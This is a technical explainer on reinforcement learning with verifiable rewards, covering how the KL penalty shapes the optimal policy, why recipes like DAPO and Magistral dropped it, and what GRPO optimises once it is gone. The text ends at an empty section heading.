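# Reinforcement Learning on Verifiable Rewards Without a KL Penalty: What It Optimises and Which Correct Answers Survive

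## What does the KL penalty do when the reward is simply right or wrong?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, mostly mathematics and code. The model writes many attempts at each problem, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores outputs with a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. It usually included a safeguard called the KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. Many RLVR recipes adopted this penalty, and some recent ones have dropped it.

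Most problems have more than one correct solution, and a right-or-wrong reward is the same for all of them. With the KL penalty, a short calculation shows how the trained model should divide its probability among these solutions.

### Policies, verifiers and rollouts

A prompt is the text the model receives, such as a competition problem. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and π(y) is the probability it assigns to output y. The reference model, π₀, is a frozen model, usually a copy of the policy from the start of training. A rollout is one output sampled from the policy during training.

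The verifier is the automatic check that gives each output a reward r(y), 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) lists the common kinds: matching a final answer against a known answer, running generated code against unit tests, and checking a constraint such as a required format. A clumsy program and an elegant one both get a reward of 1 if they pass the tests. Accuracy here means the total probability that a policy puts on correct outputs for a prompt, which equals the expected reward because the reward is 0 or 1.

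A prompt with three possible outputs is enough to illustrate most of the mathematics. Suppose the reference model gives 20% probability to a correct answer A, 10% to a different correct answer B, and 70% to a wrong answer, so its accuracy is 30%. A and B can each represent a single output or a strategy, meaning a group of outputs that solve the problem the same way in different words.

Most work on RLVR uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for each prompt. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one, and a clipping rule limits how much one batch can change any token's probability. Suppose a group of ten contains two As, one B and seven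 wrong answers. The average reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.65 and each correct answer has +1.53, whether it is an A or a B. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) also describes Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would make the advantages −0.3 and +0.7.

Researchers often report results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. For a single prompt with accuracy p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so the reference model in the example has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@8 of 94%. In practice p has to be estimated, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) showed that putting the measured share of correct samples into this formula gives an answer that is too low on average. The paper's estimator uses n samples, c of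 them correct, and calculates the chance that k of the n, picked without replacement, include at least one correct sample. With 3 correct out of 10 and k = 5, it gives 0.92, while the original formula gives 0.83. On a single prompt, pass@k depends only on accuracy, so a policy that always gives the correct answer A has the same pass@k as one that gives A half the time and another correct answer, B, the other half.

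### The penalised objective and its optimum

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. From the policy to the reference model it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

with the sum running over all outputs and natural logarithms throughout. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

With its arguments in this order, the divergence is called reverse KL, and it averages over the policy's own outputs. As Lambert explains, the penalty is large when the policy puts substantial probability where the reference model puts little. It is much smaller when the policy stops producing something that the reference model produces. In the example, a policy that never gives the wrong answer and keeps A and B at 2:1 has a divergence of log(1/0.3), or about 1.20, from the reference. With the arguments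 swapped, the divergence would be infinite, because the reference model gives 70% probability to an output that the policy never produces.

The penalised objective is the expected reward minus β times this divergence:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The coefficient β sets the exchange rate between reward and distance from the reference model. To find the best policy for a given β > 0, first take −β outside and gather everything under one logarithm:

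J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] ).

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities in square brackets do not add up to one. Call their sum Z and divide each of them by it, which gives a proper distribution:

πᵦ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting πᵦ back in turns the objective into

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ πᵦ).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals πᵦ. So the only optimum is πᵦ, which is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled to sum to one.

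*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a second derivation of the same formula, using a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative to zero shows that, at the optimum, r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) has the same value for every output. If two outputs have equal reward, their probabilities under the reference model are therefore multiplied by the same factor.

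Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior, exp(reward/β) acts as the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. In this interpretation, the penalty helps define the target distribution, and training approximates that distribution, which the reference model and the reward already determine.

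### Why the ratio between correct answers survives

With a 0/1 reward, the factor exp(r(y)/β) is exp(1/β) for every correct output and 1 for every incorrect one. Dividing by Z rescales all outputs equally. The correct outputs A and B, which start at 20% and 10%, therefore keep their 2:1 ratio for every positive β.

| Policy | A | B | Wrong answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
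| Optimum at β = 1 | 35.9% | 17.9% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 66.66% | 33.33% | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Limit as β shrinks to 0 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 100% |

When β = 1, the correct outputs have a combined weight of 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and the wrong one has a weight of 0.7, so accuracy is 0.815/1.515, or about 54%. When β = 0.1, the factor multiplying the correct outputs' weight rises to exp(10), roughly 22,000, and the probability of the wrong answer is almost zero.

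A policy's within-correct distribution is the share of its correct probability that goes to each correct output. For the reference model, these shares are 2/3 and 1/3. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the KL divergence into three parts. It does so for the opposite order of arguments, but the same algebra works here. The first part measures the change in accuracy. The second measures the change in the within-correct distribution, weighted by the policy's accuracy, and the third does the same for the wrong outputs. Reward depends only on accuracy, so a change in accuracy can raise the reward by more than it raises the penalty. Changing the proportions among correct outputs adds to the penalty without raising the reward, so the best policy keeps the reference model's proportions. It would also keep the proportions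 among wrong outputs if there were several.

The KL penalty for raising accuracy also explains why the optimum at β = 1 is only 54% accurate. A policy with perfect accuracy and the same 2:1 ratio would score 1 − 1.20 = −0.20, compared with 0.30 for the reference model and about 0.42 for the optimum. At β = 0.1, the perfect policy's penalty is only 0.12, so it scores 0.88, which matches the optimum's score to four decimal places.

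GRPO changes the arithmetic slightly because it replaces raw rewards with advantages. Mroueh analysed GRPO with a KL penalty and no clipping, assuming each round of training reaches its exact optimum. Subtracting the group average doesn't change the optimum, since it shifts every output's score equally. Dividing by the standard deviation widens the gap between the scores of right and wrong outputs from 1 to 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy of the policy that generated the rollouts. This has the same effect as a smaller β. In the example, the gap starts at 2.18, and one full round at β = 1 would bring accuracy to about 79%, instead of 54% with raw rewards. All correct outputs are still multiplied by the same factor, so the probabilities of A and B stay at 2:1.

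### The conditioned reference

As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches a simple limit. Write q for the accuracy of the reference model. The optimal probability of a correct output is

πᵦ(y) = π₀(y) / ( q + (1 − q) · exp(−1/β) ),

and since exp(−1/β) goes to zero, this tends to π₀(y)/q. The probability of each wrong output tends to zero. What remains is the reference model restricted to correct outputs and rescaled to sum to one: the conditioned reference. In the example it gives A two thirds and B one third.

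Rejection sampling produces the same distribution without any training. It samples from the reference model until an output passes the verifier, and keeps that output. If the reference model is right 30% of the time, this takes a little over three draws on average. An ideally trained policy would give the same outputs at the same rates in a single draw. Korbak and colleagues give a similar example of a dialogue system that must never curse, in which outputs with a curse word get probability zero and all others have their original probabilities multiplied by the same constant. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses the conditioned reference as an explicit training target, instead of one implied by the reward and the penalty.

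What singles it out is closeness to the reference model. Many distributions have perfect accuracy, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the conditioned reference has the smallest divergence from the reference model of them all. For any policy π with perfect accuracy,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = log(1/q) + KL(π ‖ conditioned reference).

The first term is the smallest KL divergence that a policy can have if it is never wrong, 1.20 in the example. The second is the extra divergence from changing the proportions of the correct answers. The total is 1.26 for an even split between A and B, 1.61 for a policy that always answers A, and 2.30 for one that always answers B. All of these policies earn a reward of exactly 1, so their scores differ only because of the penalty. They differ at any positive β, although the differences shrink as β does.

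Keeping the proportions between correct answers ignores their quality, so it can preserve a mix nobody would choose. If the reference model is right 30% of the time and reaches a correct and unusually clear proof once in 100,000 attempts, the conditioned reference still produces that proof only about once in 30,000 draws, while a clumsy correct solution that the reference model favours stays common. The rule preserves the variety of correct answers in the reference model but doesn't add to it.

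The analysis above describes the best of all possible distributions for each prompt separately. A neural network shares its parameters across prompts and may be unable to represent these distributions. Even if it can, training may not find them. Dymetman warns that a very small β can fail in practice for such reasons.

### How β sets the accuracy

The odds of a correct output at the optimum are the odds under the reference model multiplied by exp(1/β). In the example, the reference odds are 3 to 7, so at β = 1 they become 8.15 to 7, which is the 54% accuracy from before. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* states the same result with the logistic function and notes that accuracy stays below 100% for every positive β unless the reference model is already perfect.

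Dymetman turns the relation around and asks which β gives a chosen accuracy μ:

β = 1 / ( log( μ/(1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − q)/q ) ).

Suppose the goal is 90% accuracy, or odds of 9 to 1. A reference model with 10% accuracy starts at odds of 1 to 9, so the odds must grow by a factor of 81, which requires a β of about 0.23. From a 50% start, the odds need to grow only by a factor of 9, and β can be about 0.45. A model that starts at 90% needs no change, which corresponds to an infinite β. The running example starts at 30%, so it needs a β of about 0.33.

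The same β therefore leads to different accuracies for different models, and Dymetman argues that target accuracy is the more meaningful quantity to fix. To do this, one can estimate q by running the verifier on a batch of samples from the reference model, then compute β from the formula. The same issue arises within a single training run, where one β usually covers prompts of very different difficulty. If β is set so that the optimal accuracy is 90% on a prompt that starts at 10%, the optimum is nearly 99% for a prompt that starts at 50% and only 45% for one that starts at 1%. A weaker penalty raises all three, which is one attraction of a small β. In theory, it does not reduce variety among correct outputs, because the ratios of their probabilities are the same at every positive β.

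However, the derivation divides by β, so it does not apply when β is exactly zero. The reward then depends only on the total probability of being correct. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) note in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that it does not constrain how that probability is divided among the correct answers. A policy that always answers A is therefore allowed, but *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that this does not mean every training method ends up there. Is there a single target at β = 0, and if so, what is it? Do models trained without the penalty keep A and B at 2:1, or does their probability drift towards one of the two?

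## Which recipes dropped the penalty, and for what reasons?

Between early 2024 and March 2025, the KL penalty coefficient β in prominent published recipes fell from 0.04 to 0.001, and several recipes then set it to zero. The teams that dropped the penalty gave various reasons, but few reported training the same model with and without it. Other teams kept a small penalty, and some of them replaced the reference model during training, which changes what the penalty does.

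### From 0.04 to 0.001

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), with a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.04. The tasks were mathematics problems, but the rewards came from a learned reward model, and a policy can learn to produce outputs that such a model scores too highly. DeepSeek gave preventing this over-optimisation as the usual reason for a KL penalty.

GRPO adds the KL penalty directly to the training loss, so the advantages depend only on the rewards. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, instead subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token. DeepSeek also described an iterative version of GRPO, which retrains the reward model on new samples and makes the current policy the new reference at the start of each round.

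A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, one that has only learned to predict text. Its rewards came from rules that check the answer and the format. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, one-fortieth of its earlier value, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The run lasted 10,400 steps, so it went through 26 reference models. According to DeepSeek, a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and updating the reference balances exploration against stability.

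### The removals of March 2025

Three papers from the same month dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used a modified GRPO to bring the base model Qwen2.5-32B to 50% on AIME 2024, a competition for US high-school students. DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning had brought the same base model to 47%. *DAPO* argues that training on human feedback should keep a model close to its starting point, but that a model learning to reason at length can move far from it, so the penalty is unnecessary.

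*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which proposed Dr. GRPO, assumes no KL penalty (β = 0) throughout, for three reasons. A rule-based verifier stays reliable when the policy moves away from the reference model, removing the reference model saves memory and computation, and accuracy might improve. For the possible gain in accuracy, it cites *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used PPO to train Qwen2.5 base models with and without a penalty and compared the runs.

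These teams had limited information about the leading laboratories' methods. The *DAPO* team complained that OpenAI had concealed the key details of its reasoning model o1, and suspected that DeepSeek had also omitted critical details from its report on R1.

### What later reports chose

Most later reports that discuss the penalty also drop it. The French company Mistral removed it in *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang, Lo and colleagues, 2025), partly because the policy "diverges substantially regardless" and partly because running a reference model takes extra compute. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, calls the removal common practice, citing DAPO, Dr. GRPO and the Chinese model GLM-4.5. It also reports that training without the penalty caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. *LORE* (2025), which describes a model for judging search results,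 dropped the penalty because supervised fine-tuning (training on example outputs) had already taught the model how to reason and format its answers.

NVIDIA kept a very small KL penalty in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes prolonged training (also known as ProRL) of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek kept the penalty as an option. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

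| Recipe | Date | β | Reference reset? | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | Feb 2024 | 0.04 | Each round, in the iterative version | Limits over-optimisation of a learned reward model |
| OpenAI o1 | 2024 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Jan 2025 | 0.001 | Every 400 steps | Resets balance exploration and stability |
| *DAPO* | Mar 2025 | None | – | Long reasoning moves far from the start anyway |
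| Dr. GRPO, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* | Mar 2025 | None | – | Rule-based verifier; memory and computation; possible accuracy gain |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, by Hu and colleagues | Mar 2025 | None | – | Better accuracy and longer responses; less computation and tuning |
| *Magistral* | June 2025 | None | – | Policy moves away regardless; computation; penalty hindered training |
| *Scaling Up RL* | July 2025 | 0.0001 | When validation scores fall or stall | Stability and variety in sampling |
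| *Olmo 3* | Dec 2025 | None | – | Freer updates, with no instability |
| *LORE* | Dec 2025 | None | – | Fine-tuned model no longer needs the constraint |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Dec 2025 | Varies by domain; weak or none for mathematics | No schedule given with the objective | Best strength differs by domain |

### Does long reasoning make the penalty pointless?

DAPO's argument for dropping the penalty starts from the fact that reasoning models move far from their reference, but that alone does not show that they need to. R1-Zero began at 15.6% accuracy on AIME 2024. On a problem with that starting accuracy, a policy that always answers correctly needs a divergence of only log(1/0.156), or 1.86 nats. If the starting model succeeds once in a million attempts, the minimum is 13.8 nats.

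But a neural network can't simply delete its wrong outputs. It has to learn a method that produces correct ones, which for a base model may mean writing long chains of reasoning that it rarely produced before. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 77.9% as its responses grew much longer. So some of the movement away from the reference is probably useful, even though the minimum needed is small. The DAPO argument is most convincing for base models, which have the most to learn about reasoning at length.

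A given β is also more restrictive for longer outputs, because the divergence from the reference adds up over tokens. If the average divergence is 0.01 per token, a 1,000-token output has a total divergence of 10, and at β = 0.04 the penalty is 0.4. A 30,000-token output has a divergence of 300 and a penalty of 12, when the largest possible reward is 1. Lowering β to 0.001 reduces the longer output's penalty to 0.3. DeepSeekMath limited outputs to 1,024 tokens, while R1-Zero's limit was 32,768 and later 65,536. This was a good reason to use a smaller β for R1-Zero, but it didn't require setting β to zero.

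DeepSeek pointed out that PPO's KL penalty accumulates over an output and can therefore discourage long responses. GRPO's version compares the policy with the reference model token by token on outputs already sampled, without penalising the policy for choosing a longer output.

### Is a verifier safe without one?

In human-feedback training, the reward model learns from outputs of a particular model and is most accurate on similar outputs. The KL penalty keeps the policy producing such outputs. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that a program comparing a final answer with the known one is just as accurate on an unusual solution as on a typical one.

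DeepSeek's experience supports the distinction. It avoided neural reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. In the final stage of R1, it used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, after finding that longer exposure could lead to such exploitation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* used rules to reward reasoning and agent tasks, and a language model with a scoring guide for general ones. DeepSeek's example of a domain where the penalty can be weak or absent is mathematics, where answers are also easy to check. It gave no accuracy figures for this finding.

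A verifier can still miss errors, as when a faulty program passes incomplete tests, and NVIDIA's team cites overfitting to spurious rewards as one reason to keep a penalty. Even with a perfect verifier, training can change anything about the output that the verifier does not check. In Mistral's early experiments for *Magistral*, which did not constrain the output language, the model often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. R1-Zero also mixed languages, so its penalty of 0.001, with regular resets of the reference model, was evidently too weak to prevent this. Mistral and DeepSeek both added a reward for consistent language.

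Removing the penalty need not make a model forget its other skills. Mistral trained Magistral Medium without one, and the model's score on the company's internal test of function calling went from 87.2 before reinforcement learning to 87.4 after. Its score on a test of instruction following rose from 86.8 to 87.4. Its training used only text, yet its score on MMMU, a test that includes images, rose by 5 percentage points to 70%. However, a model can keep all its scores while using fewer kinds of solution.

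### How much does the reference model cost?

A KL penalty requires keeping a frozen copy of the model in memory and running every output through it to calculate the reference probabilities. In a common setup, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser, and the frozen copy takes about 2 more. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the copy adds roughly 64 gigabytes to the 512 needed for training. The extra pass requires about a third as much arithmetic as a training update on the same tokens, because an update also calculates gradients.

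Generating the rollouts often takes more resources than running the reference model. *DAPO* notes that most generation time is typically spent waiting for the longest outputs. DeepSeek reduced the memory problem by moving idle models out of GPU memory. Mistral called the compute used by the reference model unjustified but gave no figure. Hu and colleagues cited computation as one reason for dropping the penalty, although their version of PPO also trains a second network to predict rewards, which GRPO does not need.

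The penalty takes as much memory and computation at β = 0.0001 as at β = 0.04, so a team that has lowered β until the penalty has no visible effect can save both by setting β to zero. This is a sound engineering reason if the team only wants accuracy, but it does not show that the penalty had no effect on anything else.

### Does the penalty slow learning?

Hu and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with a penalty subtracted from the reward, one with a penalty in the loss, and one with neither. The version with neither had the best average accuracy on three benchmarks (MATH500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond), and its responses grew longer. Both kinds of penalty slowed training. In a separate experiment on a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model, the run without a penalty in the loss was again the most stable and accurate. They presented these comparisons as curves, without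 a table of final scores.

Their headline results compare whole recipes. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B reached 48.1% on AIME 2024, 92.2% on MATH500 and 55.5% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's R1-Zero-style model from the same base reached 47.0%, 91.6% and 55.0%, and needed ten times as many training steps. The two recipes used different algorithms and data, so the gap can't be attributed to the missing penalty.

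The ablation in *DAPO* also does not test the removal of the KL penalty. It starts with ordinary GRPO at 30% on AIME 2024 and adds five changes, which raise the score to 36%, 38%, 41%, 42% and finally 50%. The changes affect clipping, how overlong outputs are treated, how the loss is averaged and how prompts are filtered.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, reports a second direct comparison, in which the Skywork-OR1 project trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from R1's outputs. With a penalty, the policy's divergence from the reference quickly fell towards zero and accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving. Skywork then left the penalty out. Mistral also found that a penalty mainly hindered training. It described this as consistent with DAPO, although the DAPO team had argued for removing the penalty without testing that change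 separately.

Later papers cite these sources with more confidence than the evidence supports. *DARO* (2025), which weights prompts by difficulty, calls the penalty "useless or even harmful" and cites DAPO and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. But *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* said only that removing the penalty might improve performance, and it relied on Open-Reasoner-Zero for that claim. The evidence of harm therefore comes largely from Hu and colleagues' training curves in Open-Reasoner-Zero. These curves are good evidence that the penalties tested slowed training in that setup, but they don't show what β = 0.0001 does. They also measure accuracy and length, so they can't show whether one correct strategy displaced all the others.

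### The case for keeping a penalty

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* argues for keeping the KL penalty, mainly because of the model it started from. It notes that arguments for removing the penalty often concern base models, whereas its own starting model had already learned to write coherent chains of reasoning from R1's outputs. The paper reports that a penalty helped keep this model's training stable and slowed entropy collapse, in which a model becomes so certain of its next token that its samples are nearly identical. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, only delayed the collapse. The paper describes an explicit KL penalty as a stronger and more stable remedy than temperature and DAPO's changes alone.

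*LORE* drew the opposite conclusion from a similar situation, arguing that a fine-tuned model had already settled into a good format and that a penalty would only stop it from finding better reasoning. Skywork's result also suggests that the starting model alone doesn't decide whether a penalty helps, because its model had a similar background to NVIDIA's. The strength of the penalty and the choice of reference probably matter too. NVIDIA found that the KL term could dominate the loss and shrink the updates, which resembles the stagnation that Skywork saw. NVIDIA responded by resetting the reference, while Skywork removed the KL term.

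Other teams, with different starting points, kept the penalty and also got good results. The survey of R1 replications lists Light-R1 and Logic-RL as projects that used it and reported substantial improvements. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on many open base models, also keeps the term in its objective. Together with the results from DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which dropped the penalty, these projects show that models can learn with or without it.

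Some of the trouble may also come from the way programs calculate the penalty. GRPO does not compute the exact divergence over all possible outputs. For each sampled token it takes x, the reference model's probability divided by the policy's, and calculates

x − log x − 1.

Averaged over tokens sampled from the current policy, this expression gives the right divergence. But training follows its gradient, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the reference model gives a token 50% probability and the policy gives it 0.5%, so x is 100. If the policy samples this token, the correct KL gradient pushes its probability up with a weight of log x, or 4.6. The gradient of the usual estimate pushes it up with a weight of x − 1, or 99.

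*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that several common implementations do not give the intended gradient. The estimate above in effect penalises the divergence with its two arguments swapped. The paper warns against relying on it when the policy is far from the reference. DeepSeek corrected this in *DeepSeek-V3.2* by multiplying the estimate by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. The weight in the example then becomes 4.6, if the two policies are still the same. DeepSeek reported that the old version could produce noisy updates and unstable training, and that the correction helped training converge stably. A poor result with the old estimate is therefore weaker evidence against the KL penalty as defined in theory.

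### Fixed, reset and previous-policy references

A fixed reference preserves the starting model's preferences for the whole run. If training noise changes the ratio of A to B in the running example from 2:1 to 3:1, a penalty for diverging from the original model still pushes the ratio back towards 2:1, even if only weakly.

Resetting the reference to the current policy removes that pull. Exact optimisation would still preserve the 2:1 ratio, but if errors have moved the policy to 3:1 by the time of a reset, the penalty then pulls it towards 3:1. Resets also weaken the restriction on accuracy, because exact training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) again after each one. With β = 1, accuracy in the example would rise from 54% after the first round to 76% after the second and 90% after the third. N rounds give the same result as a single round with β/N.

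DeepSeek reset R1-Zero's reference on a regular schedule, while NVIDIA reset its reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When NVIDIA's first run became unstable and its scores declined, the team reset the reference and continued with the same settings, and the scores improved again. A later reset helped the model recover from a sharp fall in coding performance. Each reset also restarted the optimiser, so these improvements cannot be attributed to the new reference alone, but they suggest that keeping an old reference can become a problem during long training.

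The reference can also change gradually. For *Magistral*, Mistral tried a moving average of the policy's weights as the reference, but found it simpler to adjust the clipping limit by hand. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proposes a method built around such a moving average.

The most recent reference a penalty can use is the policy that produced the current rollouts. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this kind of penalty in its GRPO baseline. The coefficient is 0.04, as in DeepSeekMath, but the reference changes with every new batch of rollouts. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed on tasks that gave a sparse reward only at the end, and its error rate rose during training. The paper says the penalty helps by keeping training stable when it reuses the same rollouts for several passes, since the policy can otherwise drift too far from the one that generated them. Hu and colleagues made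 only one policy update per batch of rollouts, which may partly explain why they could train stably without any penalty.

A recipe with β = 0 can therefore still limit how far each update goes. GRPO's clipping rule does this, and DeepSeek-V3.2 adds a filter that ignores wrong outputs when the policy has moved too far from the one that sampled them. These limits do not restrict the total distance from the starting model. If one batch happens to shift probability from B to A, the next batch starts from the new ratio, and the objective has no term that pulls the policy back to 2:1.

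## What is the optimum once the penalty is gone?

With β set to zero, no single policy is best for a prompt with several correct answers. A policy that spreads its probability over a thousand correct solutions scores the same as one that always gives one of them. Other parts of a training recipe and the limits of the model itself can still favour some correct answers over others.

### Every fully correct policy is optimal

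Without the penalty, the objective is accuracy, which can't exceed 1 and equals 1 exactly when wrong outputs have no probability. The optimal policies are therefore all the distributions over correct outputs. As Dymetman points out, these include every policy that always gives one particular correct answer, and every mixture of such policies. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* adds that every optimal policy is a stationary point, so once a policy reaches one, the objective's gradient doesn't move it to another.

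In the running example, where the reference model gives A 20% and B 10%, four fully correct policies tie at β = 0 but not at β = 0.1:

| Policy | A | B | Score at β = 0 | KL from the reference | Score at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1.61 | 0.839 |
| Always B | 0% | 100% | 1 | 2.30 | 0.770 |
| Even split | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1.26 | 0.874 |
| Conditioned reference | 66.7% | 33.3% | 1 | 1.20 | 0.880 |

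With two correct outputs, A and B, the optimal policies form a line from "always A" to "always B". With m correct outputs, m − 1 of their probabilities can vary freely, and m can be enormous because the solution to a mathematics problem can be worded in so many acceptable ways.

The objective is just as flat before training reaches perfect accuracy. If the reference model moved five percentage points of probability from A to B, its accuracy would still be 30%. Changing the 2:1 ratio does not by itself raise the objective at any stage of training.

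A language model gives every possible output some positive probability, so it can only approach these optima. It can approach any of them, and which one depends on the path training takes.

### Why a vanishing penalty differs from no penalty

The conditioned reference scores 0.405β higher than "always A", where 0.405 is the difference between their divergences. The gap is 0.04 at β = 0.1 and 0.0004 at β = 0.001, and it reaches zero only at β = 0.

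The simpler function −βx² behaves the same way. For any positive β, however small, its only maximum is at x = 0. At β = 0 the function is zero everywhere, so every x is a maximum and x = 0 is no longer special. Dymetman makes the same point about policies. Comparing two policies first and then shrinking β preserves their ranking, but setting β to zero before comparing them loses the ranking.

As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the policy closest to the reference among those with the highest possible accuracy. When β is exactly zero, all policies with that accuracy are equally optimal, however far they are from the reference.

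The order of the steps matters when a model can't be perfectly accurate. Dymetman compares two policies on a prompt with three correct outputs and two wrong ones. One policy is 93% accurate and keeps the reference model's proportions among correct outputs. The other is 98% accurate but gives 88% of its probability to a single answer, which had 18% under the reference model. For β below about 0.064, the concentrated policy scores higher. A small penalty therefore favours the policy that keeps the proportions only when the two accuracies are almost equal.

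### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO trains on advantages instead of raw rewards, so its effective objective could favour some correct answers over others. Davis and Recht (2025) worked out that objective in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*

For one prompt with accuracy p and a very large group of rollouts, each rollout has an advantage of (r − p)/√(p(1 − p)). The training update averages each advantage multiplied by the gradient of that rollout's log-probability. Subtracting p has no effect on this average, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own outputs. What remains is the gradient of accuracy divided by the standard deviation:

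average update = ∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇( 2 · arcsin √p ).

The last step holds because the derivative of 2 · arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). GRPO therefore performs gradient ascent on 2 · arcsin √p, which rises from 0 at zero accuracy to about 3.14 at perfect accuracy. The reference model in the example scores 1.16, and all four policies in the table score 3.14. Because this function increases with accuracy, two policies tie on it exactly when they are equally accurate.

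Other methods differ only in the function they climb:

| Method | Function of accuracy p |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, which uses raw rewards | p |
| GRPO | 2 · arcsin √p |
| GRPO with the variance in place of the standard deviation | close to log( p/(1 − p) ) |
| Fine-tuning on the policy's own correct samples | log p, or close to it |

The result also holds for small groups. Davis and Recht prove that if a rollout's weight depends only on its own reward and on how many of the other rollouts are correct, the average update performs gradient ascent on some function of p. The proof assumes fresh rollouts for each update. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) distinguishes this case from GRPO's original objective, which allows several updates on rollouts from an older policy.

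The division does change how much each prompt counts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that GRPO's update for a group equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by a contrast between its correct and incorrect rollouts. Without the division, the multiplier is the square of the standard deviation. For three correct rollouts out of ten, the multiplier is 0.46 with the division and 0.21 without it. For one out of ten, it is 0.30 with the division and 0.09 without it, so the division raises the harder prompt's relative weight. They calculated that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, the division raises very easy and very hard prompts' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

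This reweighting can affect a model that has to trade accuracy on one prompt for accuracy on another. But Davis and Recht note that a sufficiently flexible model has the same optima under all of these functions, namely perfect accuracy on every prompt. They see no reason to prefer any of them to plain accuracy.

When every rollout in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero and the group produces no update. A policy with 99% accuracy gets such a group about 90% of the time if the group size is ten. Updates therefore become rarer as the policy approaches full accuracy, whatever its mix of A and B. DAPO discards these groups and samples more prompts to replace them, which makes batches more informative without adding a preference between A and B.

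This argument assumes that each output has a fixed reward. If the reward depends on what else is in the group, as with a bonus for rare answers, the normalisation can change the balance between answers. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) analyses a diversity bonus under which two answers survive. Dividing by the standard deviation moved the point where training settles by up to 0.19, and trained 9-billion-parameter models ended within 0.01 of the predictions.

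### Length rules

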